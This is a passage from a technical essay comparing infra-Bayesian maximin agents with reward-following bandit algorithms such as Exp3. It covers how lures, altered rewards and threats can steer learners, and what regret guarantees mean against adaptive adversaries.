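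In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value before bidding and keeps a separate record of results for each value. A seller that charges one fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average. It sells every time at a price of 1/4, half the time at 1/2 and a quarter of the time at 1, so each price earns 300 over 1,200 rounds.

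Now suppose the seller allows only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and gets nothing. A bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that. The buyer chooses whichever bid has earned more so far at the current value.

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout. It gains 1 each time in the free period and breaks even afterwards.
- When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the free period and loses 1/2 each time after it. The accumulated gain lasts until round 1,200, so the buyer never stops bidding 1.
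- When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. The gain runs out three times as fast as it built up, and the buyer stops bidding 1 at round 800.

The seller earns nothing in the free period, 200 from round 601 to 800, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer still buys half the time. Its total is 400 instead of 300. The buyer ends up with 150, all from free items worth 1. A steady price of 1/4 would have left it with 300.

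The buyer uses up its early surplus, as the greedy agent did in the interval bandit, but here the seller keeps what the buyer overpays and so profits from the lure.

With more bids and a more careful schedule, the seller can get almost all of the items' value, which is 600 in this example. Braverman and colleagues prove this for every "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an arm whose total reward so far is well below the best arm's. Exp3 and many other standard algorithms are mean-based. The seller can fix the schedule before the first round and doesn't need to know how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers bidding for the same item.

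The buyer's willingness to go on paying 1 for an item worth 1/2 is understandable because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, it does not know the schedule and cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They also describe a learner that avoids the problem by comparing its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values. In the example, the buyer would notice that it stopped bidding 1 at round 800 when the item was worth 1/4, and that it should have done the same when the item was worth 1/2. Against this learner, the seller can do essentially no better than the best fixed price. Low regret against fixed bids is therefore not enough to determine whether a seller can exploit a learner.

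### Steering people

People, too, can be steered by real rewards. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had participants choose repeatedly between two squares. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. A person who always chose the same square would have earned 25 rewards, whichever square it was.

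Training an adversary directly on people would have taken too many trials, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people in an earlier experiment, then trained the adversary on that network. Against this adversary, 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. A similar adversary led Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

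The adversary did this mostly by timing. Against Q-learning, it gave the target a few rewards in the first half of the task and gave the other square none. This kept the learner's probability of choosing the target at around 70% to 80%. Later it had to use up the other square's 25 rewards, so it placed them on trials when the learner would probably choose the target and miss them. It also gave the target more rewards then, to offset any of the other square's rewards that the learner found. The adversary trained on human choices also placed the target's rewards where people would see them and the other square's where they wouldn't.

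In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small neural networks to people's choices under adversarial reward schedules and classed 36% of the people as resistant to steering. The resistant people had been close to indifferent between the options beforehand, and the fitted models predicted fairly well who would be susceptible (a correlation of −0.60). Another version of *Attractor Inversion* reports that, in the two-choice task, the only significant shifts were in how people responded to choices that earned nothing. This is consistent with an adversary that works largely by withholding rewards, but the evidence comes from a model of people's choices, not a direct test of the tactic.

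### What the premise needs to include

The steering premise holds for a wide range of learners, but it covers only the lure that a hostile mechanism attaches to the arm it wants chosen. It should also include steering a learner by making the other arms look bad. Jun and colleagues' attacker never changes the target arm's rewards, and Ma and Zhou's does so only when that arm would otherwise look worthless. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used rewards to attract people, but it also hid the rewards of the alternative. An agent that was suspicious only of unusually high rewards would miss much of this, because the rewards from the arm it ends up choosing may never have been unusually high.

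Steering a learner by altering the rewards it observes takes a total change of about log T against UCB and about √T against Exp3, so the average change per round becomes very small in a long game. Setting real rewards can be much more expensive, since the seller in the example gave the item away for half the game. Real rewards also leave the learner some protection, because its regret guarantee applies to the rewards it receives. Altering observed rewards removes that protection. In the example with arms A and B, the learner's recorded regret is at most 50, but it actually loses 1,900.

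## Why a worst-case agent does not respond to the lure

The learners in these attacks choose arms by the rewards they have observed, so an attacker who controls the observations can control the choice. The maximin agent in the interval bandit compares the arms by their lowest expected rewards, which are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. No sequence of rewards, genuine or altered, changes either number. They stay fixed because of how the agent represents its uncertainty, which also determines when it can learn and how an opponent might steer it by other means.

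### Credal sets and lower expectations

When a reward is either 0 or 1, a single number p, the probability of a 1, describes its whole distribution. The agent's knowledge of arm 1 is the set of all distributions with p from 0.3 to 0.7, and its knowledge of arm 2 is the set with p from 0.4 to 0.8. Both are credal sets, which means they are closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so p can be exactly 0.3. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. For example, using a fair coin toss to choose between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 gives p = 0.5, so the set for arm 1 must include 0.5 as well.

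If Ψ is a credal set and f is a quantity that depends on the outcome, such as the reward, then the lower expectation of f is

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ,

where E_μ[f] is the ordinary expected value of f under μ. The expected value under a mixture always lies between the values under its parts, so the agent can find the minimum by checking only the two ends of each range.

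Which end of the range is worse depends on how the agent earns reward. If it earned 1 whenever arm 1 gave a 0, the worst case would be p = 0.7, and the lower expectation of this opposite bet would also be 0.3. A Bayesian agent's values for the two bets would add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.6, and the missing 0.4 is the width of the range. The agent therefore uses 0.3 as arm 1's probability only when a low probability would hurt it, and does not believe that 0.3 is the actual probability.

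A credal set can also include the ways an opponent might choose what the agent faces. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes bets against Omega, an agent that is very good at predicting people. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and the bettor wins $1.10 for a correct answer or loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to his answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If the two correct answers are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian bettor includes this way of choosing questions in her credal set, finds that every bet has a negative lower expectation, and declines. A Bayesian could decline too, but only by giving up the assumption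 about Omega's choice.

### What the infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of

Aryal and colleagues' agent attaches two numbers to each probability distribution it considers. The result is an affine measure, which consists of a distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the return from a history, the measure values it at

a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The agent's belief is a set of affine measures, called an infradistribution, and it values each policy by the lowest value that any measure in the set gives. A measure with λ = 1 and b = 0 gives the ordinary expected return.

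The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. Suppose one hypothesis puts arm 1's reward probability at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of the hypotheses, so with equal weights arm 1 is worth 0.5 and the agent prefers it to arm 2. A Knightian mixture puts both hypotheses into the set without weights. The agent then values arm 1 at its worst case, 0.3, and prefers arm 2.

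An agent can also nest the two kinds of mixture. If it gave equal weights to the hypotheses that arm 1's range is 0.3 to 0.7 and that it is 0.6 to 0.7, it would take the minimum within each range and average the two, which gives 0.45. It would then pull arm 1 from the first round, even though it plans for the worst within each range.

If the set contains only one measure, the agent has nothing to minimise over and should behave like an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits with fixed reward probabilities. They gave a Bayesian agent and a single-measure infra-Bayesian agent the same equally weighted hypotheses and the same random numbers. The agents' regret and choice probabilities matched exactly. This is mainly a test of the program, but it also shows that the infra-Bayesian agent's caution comes entirely from having more than one measure, so with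 only one it is as easy to lure as a Bayesian agent.

### Why the update keeps the value of what did not happen

When a Bayesian agent observes something, it discards the histories that the observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian agent also stops considering them as possible futures, but it adds their expected return to the offset. If L is the observation and g is the return, each measure changes as follows:

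(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL is the part of μ that is compatible with the observation, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected return from the part that is not. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a constant return of 0 has value 0 and a constant return of 1 has value 1. The rescaling does not change how the agent ranks its options.

A guessing game adapted from *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows why the offset is useful. An agent earns 1 for naming the colour of a hidden card, which is red with probability 1/3 and black with probability 2/3. It should guess black, for an expected reward of 2/3. Suppose the agent first sees whether a lamp is on or off, but knows nothing about how the lamp relates to the card. The lamp might be on only when the card is black, or only when it is red.

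If the agent sees the lamp on and conditions every distribution in its set, the probability that the card is red can be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing either colour then has a worst-case value of 0, while choosing by coin toss has a value of 1/2. The agent therefore tosses the coin, and it would have done the same if the lamp had been off. The lamp has lowered its expected reward from 2/3 to 1/2 without giving it any information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses this effect under the name dilation. An opponent could use it to lower the agent's reward by installing a lamp.

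The table shows the same choice with the offset, assuming the agent would have guessed black if the lamp had been off. In each sum, the first number comes from the branch with the lamp on and the second is the offset.

| Choice when the lamp is on | Lamp on only if the card is black | Lamp on only if the card is red | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess black | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Guess red | 0 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 0 |
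| Toss a coin | 1/3 + 0 | 1/6 + 2/3 | 1/3 |

No other relation between lamp and card gives a lower value for any of the three choices. The agent guesses black, as it would have planned before seeing the lamp. Decision theorists call this match between plan and choice dynamic consistency.

### Why a run of high rewards changes nothing

In the interval bandit, the unknown process is a rule that sets both arms' probabilities in every round and can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent treats every rule that keeps the probabilities within their ranges as possible. As in the earlier example of arm C, the agent cannot learn from past rewards whether arm 1 is a good arm or a lure.

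For every rule that fits the past, another rule is identical up to now and sets arm 1's probability to 0.3 in the next round. So after any run of rewards, however good, arm 1's range for the next round is still 0.3 to 0.7 and its lower expectation is still 0.3.

The offset makes no difference in the interval bandit because the process can set both arms to their lowest probabilities after every history. The offset mattered in the guessing game because a lamp that made one guess bad when it was on had to make the same guess good when it was off.

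### Learning what stays fixed

A worst-case agent can learn if some limits on the process are fixed but unknown to the agent at the start. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, for example, each arm has a fixed credal set, and a hypothesis assigns a set to each arm. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round it pulls an arm, and an adversary can pick any distribution from that arm's set.

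Kosoy gives the example of a system that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. People from one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema varies with the weather, the films and the lights. The system can learn the total from experience, but it has to plan for the worst split.

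Regret in this setting compares the agent with the best guaranteed value:

regret = N · (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (lowest expected total reward of the agent over N rounds).

Both parts are calculated under the true hypothesis. In the interval bandit, the first part is 0.4N, so always pulling arm 2 has zero regret on this measure, although it can earn 0.3 less per round than the better arm.

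Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the outcomes are informative enough to narrow the set. It therefore assumes the most favorable limits on the adversary that fit the outcomes, and the worst case within those limits. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret is at most of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant factor depends on the number of unknown parameters and the shape of the credal sets.

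This bound does not cover an interval bandit in which the agent has to learn the ranges from rewards alone, because the theorem requires hypotheses stated as equations, such as "the expected number of trips equals this number". Kosoy warns that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward. She does not give the argument and describes this as an obstacle from her early attempts.

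With only two arms, Exp3, an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm, comes close to the maximin agent's guarantee without knowing the ranges. Over T rounds, it earns at most order √T less than the best arm in hindsight, and arm 2 yields at least 0.4 per round on average. Exp3 may still follow lures along the way.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to many other kinds of decision, including tasks with several steps. They call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below order T^p, with p less than 1, under every hypothesis in the class. Roughly, learnability depends on how much reward the agent can lose under hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current beliefs. For bandits like Kosoy's, they improve the regret bound from quadratic to linear in the number of unknown parameters. They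 do not address how to run the algorithm efficiently.

Appel and Kosoy also note that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose one hypothesis gives arm 1 a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and another gives it a range of 0.6 to 0.7. If arm 1's average reward is always 0.65 and arm 2's is 0.4, both hypotheses are true, and the more favourable one guarantees 0.6. To average 0.6, the agent has to pull arm 1 in at least 80% of rounds. This worst-case agent does respond to high rewards, and a mechanism could attract it by giving an average reward of 0.65 for a while. Aryal and colleagues' agent ignores the lure because it has only one hypothesis about the ranges, so it has nothing to learn about arm 1.

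An agent that learns in this way still has some protection against being fooled indefinitely. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes predictions by simulating a market in which bettors wager on outcomes. There is one bettor for each hypothesis, plus a pessimist who profits when rewards fall short of the market's prediction. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so the pessimist cannot keep winning. This limits the algorithm's total overestimate of its rewards over T rounds to at most order √T.

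### Where the intervals come from

The maximin agent's protection depends on the numbers 0.3 and 0.4, which Aryal and colleagues give it. In practice someone would have to find these numbers, and using past rewards, the obvious source, would make the lure work again. If arm 1 has given 70 rewards in 100 pulls, a standard 95% confidence interval for its average runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. An agent that used this as arm 1's range would value the arm at 0.61 and pull it. The interval is reliable only if the reward probability stays the same, and a hostile mechanism can change it.

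A better source is one the opponent cannot influence. If the arms were slot machines, an inspector could examine their mechanisms, or a regulator could enforce a minimum payout. For the traffic lights, Kosoy suggests using mathematical models and simulations to work out which quantities stay fixed and which can vary.

This is much harder for an agent that has to deal with the world in general. A commenter in the discussion of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that designers need learning algorithms because they do not know much of what the agent will need to know, and writing in even what they do know takes too much work. The agent's hypotheses therefore have to be very broad and mostly uninformative, which gives a maximin agent little help in choosing. If both arms could pay anything from 0 to 1, for example, both would have a lower expectation of 0, and the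 agent would have no reason to prefer either.

### Beliefs that never narrow

Broad ranges can also stop an agent from learning, a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. An agent that knows nothing about the coin starts with every possible opinion, so its probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1. After it sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips, each opinion moves towards 0.5, but some were so firm that they hardly move, so the range is still 0 to 1.

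The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short derivation. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and the evidence has probability p₁ under the first and p₂ under the second, neither of them zero. An agent that gave the first hypothesis probability q now gives it

p₁q / (p₁q + p₂(1 − q)).

This is 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, and it takes every value in between as q varies. So if the agent's set contained every q from 0 to 1 before the evidence, it still contains every value from 0 to 1 afterwards.

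Excluding extreme opinions does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent starts with every prior that gives heads a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. One of these priors is equivalent to having already seen 2,800 heads in 10,000 flips. After 500 heads in 1,000 more flips, it gives heads a probability of 3,300/11,000, or 0.3. Vallinder proves that for any value inside the starting range and any sequence of flips, some prior in the set ends up at that value, so the range never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

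Joyce, the philosopher whose view Vallinder criticises, accepts inertia in the coin example. He argues that if you know nothing about a coin's bias, you also know nothing about how its flips should change your opinion. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues instead that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

An agent can avoid this by limiting how firm its priors are. In the coin example, if each prior is only as firm as two earlier flips, the agent can start with a range of 0 to 1, and 500 heads in 1,000 flips will narrow it to between 0.499 and 0.501. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails, but that does not work without a limit on firmness. The prior with 2,800 heads and 7,200 tails is within a ratio limit of four to one, but it still gives 0.3 after the same 1,000 flips.

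The infra-Bayesian update alone does not prevent belief inertia. Suppose arm 1's reward probability is fixed at either 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent assigns no weights to the two possibilities. Always pulling arm 2 guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 per round. Any policy that might pull arm 1 has a lower expected reward if arm 1's probability is 0.3 and arm 2's is 0.4. The maximin agent therefore chooses never to pull arm 1, and dynamic consistency keeps it to that plan. It would still never pull arm 1 even if it could observe that arm's rewards without pulling it, because an arm with a reward probability of 0.3 can produce a run of rewards by chance.

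The learning results avoid this by using regret as the objective instead of the highest guaranteed reward across all hypotheses together. Kosoy's algorithm is designed to have low regret under each hypothesis separately, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also considers agents that minimise average regret under a prior. In the interval bandit, inertia is reasonable because the process can change the probabilities in every round, but it would be a failure to learn if the probabilities were fixed.

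### Steering with threats

Even an agent that ignores lures may respond to threats. Adding a distribution to a credal set can lower the minimum expected reward but not raise it. If an opponent convinces the maximin agent that arm 1's expected reward could be as high as 0.95, the agent still chooses arm 2, because arm 1's lower expectation remains 0.3. But if the opponent convinces it that arm 2's expected reward could be as low as 0.25, arm 2's lower expectation falls below arm 1's and the agent switches to arm 1.

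A threat can require much less of the opponent than a lure. The opponent does not have to provide any rewards or carry out the threat, and the agent does not have to think the threat likely. The Bayesian agent with a uniform prior values arm 1 at 0.5 and arm 2 at 0.6. If it gives the threat probability ε, arm 2 is worth 0.6 − 0.35ε, so the agent switches to arm 1 only if ε is above about 0.29. The maximin agent, however, switches as soon as it accepts that the threat is possible.

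The effect of a false threat can also be permanent. Once the agent has moved to arm 1, it no longer sees arm 2's rewards. Even if it did, a long run of high rewards would not raise arm 2's lower expectation back to 0.4, for the same reason that a lure cannot raise arm 1's.

Aryal and colleagues' agent is safe from this in its original form, because its update never adds possibilities to its set. The opponent would have to influence whoever supplies the ranges. An agent that estimated its own ranges would be more exposed. If arm 2 has given 60 rewards in 100 pulls, its 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.50. An attacker who deleted 21 of those rewards from the records would bring the lower end to just under 0.3. Making the other arm look worse is also the method that worked against UCB and Exp3.

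More sophisticated infra-Bayesian agents can fall for promises too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a version of its Morse code example in which the agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but assigns prior weights to the hypotheses. The messages again offer a long run of rewards for taking a costly action. The agent reasons that an enemy able to send such messages would have used that control to hurt it directly. It concludes that something must be forcing the enemy to send the messages and keep the promise, so it complies. As in the Bayesian version, this behavior requires a contrived prior.

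Weights can at least make threats less effective. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that arm 2 could give a reward as low as 0.25, and the rest to the original range. Arm 2's lower expectation is then 0.4 − 0.15w, which falls below 0.3 only if w is more than two thirds. However, the agent needs grounds for giving the threat a probability, and maximin was justified on the assumption that it had none. The defence also weakens as the threatened outcome gets worse. If rewards cannot go below 0, even the worst threat changes the agent's choice only if its weight is above 0.25. If the threat is that arm 2 will give −1,000, a weight of about one in ten thousand is enough.

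## Whether safety requires ignoring past rewards

Ignoring rewards protects the maximin agent from lures, but the agent also gains nothing when arm 1 really is better. Aryal and colleagues defend giving up that gain in exchange for a guaranteed 0.4 per round. Their defence is weaker if another agent can follow rewards and still earn almost 0.4 per round whatever the mechanism does, as Exp3 can, at least over many rounds.

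### How Exp3 works

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed Exp3 for slot machines whose rewards an adversary controls completely. The algorithm keeps a weight w for each of the K arms, starting at 1, and has one setting, γ, between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Exp3 gives each arm the probability p = (1 − γ) · w/W + γ/K, where W is the sum of all the weights.
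2. It draws an arm at random with these probabilities and receives a reward x between 0 and 1.
3. It estimates the pulled arm's reward as x/p and every other arm's reward as 0.
4. It multiplies each arm's weight by e raised to the power γ/K times that arm's estimated reward.

Dividing by p corrects for how rarely Exp3 pulls an arm. If an arm always gives a reward of 1 and Exp3 pulls it a tenth of the time, the estimate is 10 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true value of 1. The γ/K in the first step keeps Exp3 pulling every arm, in case one that started badly improves.

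For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.009. If the first pull is of arm 1 and gives a reward, arm 1's probability rises only from 0.5 to about 0.502, so a lure takes many rounds to work. With an average reward of 0.7 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, Exp3 needs roughly 1,600 rounds to reach a 90% chance of pulling arm 1. If arm 1's average then drops to 0.3, the probabilities take about three times as long to become equal again, the same ratio as for the greedy agent.

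Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret against the best arm in hindsight is at most

(e − 1) · γ · G + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the total reward that the best arm offered. A larger γ makes the first term worse because Exp3 explores more and reacts more strongly to noisy estimates. A smaller γ makes the second term worse because Exp3 learns more slowly. The best compromise gives a bound of about 2.63 · √(TK ln K) over T rounds.

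The proof uses the sum of the weights. An arm that has offered high rewards will have a large weight, which makes the sum large. But how fast the sum can grow depends mainly on the rewards Exp3 has received. So Exp3 must have received nearly as much reward as it would have from any single arm.

### What the bound guarantees in the interval bandit

Arm 2 gives an average reward of at least 0.4 per round, so the best arm in hindsight does too. Over 10,000 rounds the regret bound is about 310, or 0.031 per round, so Exp3's expected average reward is at least about 0.37. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves a tighter bound of √(2TK ln K) for a version of Exp3. The table shows both bounds applied to the interval bandit.

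| Rounds | Guaranteed average with the 2002 bound | Guaranteed average with the 2012 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.397 | 0.398 |

An agent that chose by coin toss in every round would be guaranteed an expected 0.35, so neither bound is useful over 100 rounds. Exp3 may do better than these proven minimums, but the theorems give no useful guarantee for a short game.

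In a long game, Exp3 gives up little compared with the maximin agent and can gain a lot. If arm 1 gives a reward of 0.7 and arm 2 gives 0.4 in each of 10,000 rounds, Exp3 earns at least 6,690 on average, while the maximin agent earns 4,000. Exp3 can also earn more when arm 1 is a lure. If arm 1 gives 0.7 per round for the first half of the game and 0.3 for the second, its rewards total 5,000, so Exp3 earns at least 4,690 on average.

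Auer and colleagues also give a variant, Exp3.S, whose guarantee is measured against sequences that switch arms a limited number of times. With one switch allowed, the benchmark in this example is to take the lure while it yields rewards and then move to arm 2, for an average reward of 0.55. Exp3.S is guaranteed an average of about 0.53 over a million rounds, but only 0.37 over 10,000.

Exp3 also works without being given the ranges. If arm 2's probability can fall to 0.2, a maximin agent that assumes it cannot fall below 0.4 may receive only 0.2 per round. Exp3 would still average at least 0.27 per round over 10,000 rounds, because arm 1 yields at least 0.3. A false threat about arm 2 does not affect Exp3 either, because it uses only the rewards it has received.

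The 2002 bound is weak when there are many arms. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, it is larger than the total reward available. Kosoy notes that adversarial bandit algorithms can already handle a limited number of arms, and she focuses on problems that may have infinitely many. In one of her examples, a doctor chooses the doses of several medicines for a patient, one of whose symptoms is hard to predict. Every combination of doses is an arm, so the doctor can't try them all. The case for worst-case reasoning is stronger there than in a bandit with two arms.

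### Following rewards on a budget

An agent that knows arm 2's guaranteed value can do much better than Exp3's bound in a short game. The greedy agent, which leaves arm 1 when that arm's average reward falls below 0.4, ends at most 0.4 short of the guarantee in total. However, it often leaves a good arm too soon, because a 0 on the first pull is enough to make it leave.

Allowing the agent a small, fixed loss solves this problem. Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 until its total is more than 2 below what arm 2 guarantees over the same number of rounds, and then pulls arm 2 for the rest of the game. Just before its last pull of arm 1 it was at most 2 behind, and that pull put it at most another 0.4 behind. Its expected total is therefore at most 2.4 below the maximin guarantee, whatever the mechanism does. The agent expects at least 0.376 per round over 100 rounds and about 0.3998 over 10,000.

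If arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.7 throughout, this agent has less than a 1% chance of ever leaving it through bad luck. It will almost certainly collect about 70 over 100 rounds, compared with the maximin agent's 40 if arm 2 has a mean of 0.4. This shows that an agent can respond to rewards in the interval bandit at almost no risk to the guarantee, even in a game of 100 rounds. The rule does not give low regret, however, because the agent never finds out whether arm 2's mean is 0.8.

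### What the guarantees assume about the adversary

Exp3's bound holds against an adaptive adversary if the adversary sets each round's rewards before the agent's random draw in that round. The rewards must also lie in a known range, and the agent must see the rewards it actually gets. The attacks on Exp3 showed that someone who alters the observed rewards can use the guarantee against the agent.

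The condition about the current draw matters less than it seems. Suppose the mechanism does react to the current pull, as Aryal and colleagues fear, giving a reward of 0.3 if the agent pulls arm 1 and 0.4 if it pulls arm 2. Exp3 behaves just as it would if the mechanism had fixed those two rewards in advance. If the mechanism also displays high rewards on the arm the agent isn't pulling, they make no difference, because Exp3 always estimates an unpulled arm's reward as 0.

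The bound is also only an average over Exp3's random draws. Auer and colleagues point out that the results of individual games vary widely, so regret can be of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. This happens because dividing by p produces very large estimates for arms that Exp3 rarely pulls. A modified algorithm, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to the estimates to keep them from being far too low. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version, its regret over T rounds is at most 5.15 · √(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this bound for the interval bandit is about 1,400 over 10,000 rounds, so the guaranteed average is only about 0.26. Over a million rounds, it is about 0.386. Near-certainty in a single game therefore requires far more rounds than a good result on average.

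### The lowest worst-case regret

Aryal and colleagues base their claim of lower worst-case regret on comparing two policies. Always pulling arm 2 can yield 0.3 less reward per round than the better arm, and always pulling arm 1 can yield 0.5 less. A random mixture of the two arms has lower worst-case regret than either policy.

Suppose an agent pulls arm 2 with probability q in every round. If the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2, its expected regret is 0.5(1 − q). If they are 0.7 and 0.4, it is 0.3q. Raising q reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

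0.5(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 5/8.

The worst-case expected regret is then 0.1875 per round, compared with 0.3 for the maximin agent. Over 10,000 rounds the difference adds up to 1,125. But the guaranteed reward is also lower, at 0.3625, because the agent still pulls arm 1 in three eighths of the rounds, when that arm may yield only 0.3.

No agent can reduce its worst-case regret below 0.1875 per round by learning. Suppose the mechanism sets the arms' reward probabilities to 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 3/8 and to 0.7 and 0.4 otherwise, choosing independently in every round. Each arm then gives an average reward of 0.55, so every agent averages 0.55 however it chooses. The better arm in each round averages 0.7375, which is 0.1875 more. On this measure, Aryal and colleagues are right that past rewards are useless, but their agent does not have the lowest worst-case regret.

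If a classical Bayesian agent's prior for each round gives those two cases probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8, the agent is indifferent between the arms. It could therefore use the 5/8 mixture and have lower worst-case regret than the infra-Bayesian agent, so the reported advantage does not hold against every classical agent.

Always pulling arm 2 minimises this regret in one case, when the mechanism sets the probabilities in response to the agent's pull. It can then cause a regret of 0.5 whenever the agent pulls arm 1 and 0.3 whenever it pulls arm 2, so mixing in pulls of arm 1 only increases the regret. But Aryal and colleagues' mechanism sets the probabilities at the start of the round, so it cannot tailor them to the outcome of a random draw.

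The table compares the four agents over 10,000 rounds, with all figures per round.

| Agent | Guaranteed expected reward | Worst-case regret against the better arm in each round | Worst-case regret against the best fixed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Arm 2 with probability 5/8 | 0.363 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Arm 1 with a loss budget of 2, then arm 2 | 0.3998 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
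| Exp3 | 0.369 | at least 0.188 | at most 0.031 |

The maximin agent does best only in the first column, and the agent with the loss budget does almost as well there, so the maximin agent is the wrong choice for anyone who wants low regret.

### Opponents that react to the agent's past

Regret against the best fixed arm is hard to interpret when the opponent reacts to the agent's earlier pulls. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari illustrate this with an algorithm that finds and keeps pulling an arm after which the adversary always gives every arm a low reward. The algorithm's regret stays low only because its own pulls keep the rewards of the other arms equally low.

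Their alternative, policy regret, is the reward the agent would have earned by pulling the best fixed arm from the first round, with the adversary reacting to those pulls, minus the reward it did earn. They prove that no agent can keep policy regret low against every adversary. In the proof, the adversary picks an arm that the agent may pull first. If the agent pulls that arm first, every arm gives a reward of 0 for the rest of the game. Otherwise, every arm gives 1. With two arms, the adversary can pick one that the agent has at least an even chance of pulling first, so the agent loses about half the available reward on average. Its ordinary regret is zero because both arms always give the same reward.

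A version of Exp3 that uses losses instead of rewards also has a weakness. It lowers an arm's weight whenever pulling that arm causes a loss. An opponent can run a copy of the algorithm and set each arm's loss equal to the probability that the copy currently gives that arm. With two arms, the algorithm drifts towards pulling both equally often and loses about 0.5 per round. An agent that always pulled the same arm would lose very little per round in a long game. Its losses would make the opponent's copy shift almost all its probability to the other arm, so the loss on the first arm would shrink towards zero.

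The maximin agent can also have high policy regret, so none of this is an argument for ignoring rewards. Suppose the mechanism keeps both arms at the top of their ranges if the agent pulls arm 1 first, and at the bottom if it pulls arm 2 first. The maximin agent earns 0.4 per round for the whole game, while always pulling arm 1 would have earned 0.7. A mechanism with the opposite rule would give low rewards to agents that start with arm 1.

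*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary, but it does have one in the interval bandit. Arm 2's probability cannot fall below 0.4 whatever the agent has done, so low regret still means earning close to 0.4 or more. This guarantee holds even though a reactive opponent can keep Exp3 from reaching a better outcome.

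That changes if the agent's pulls can lower the guarantee itself. Suppose a single pull of arm 1 lets the mechanism reduce arm 2's probability to 0.1 for the rest of the game. Exp3 is certain to try arm 1 eventually, and after that its guaranteed reward is only about 0.3 per round, from arm 1. It will still have low regret, because arm 1 is the better arm by then. An agent that never pulled arm 1 would have kept its guarantee of 0.4 per round. To keep that guarantee, the agent has to ignore arm 1's rewards, however high they are.

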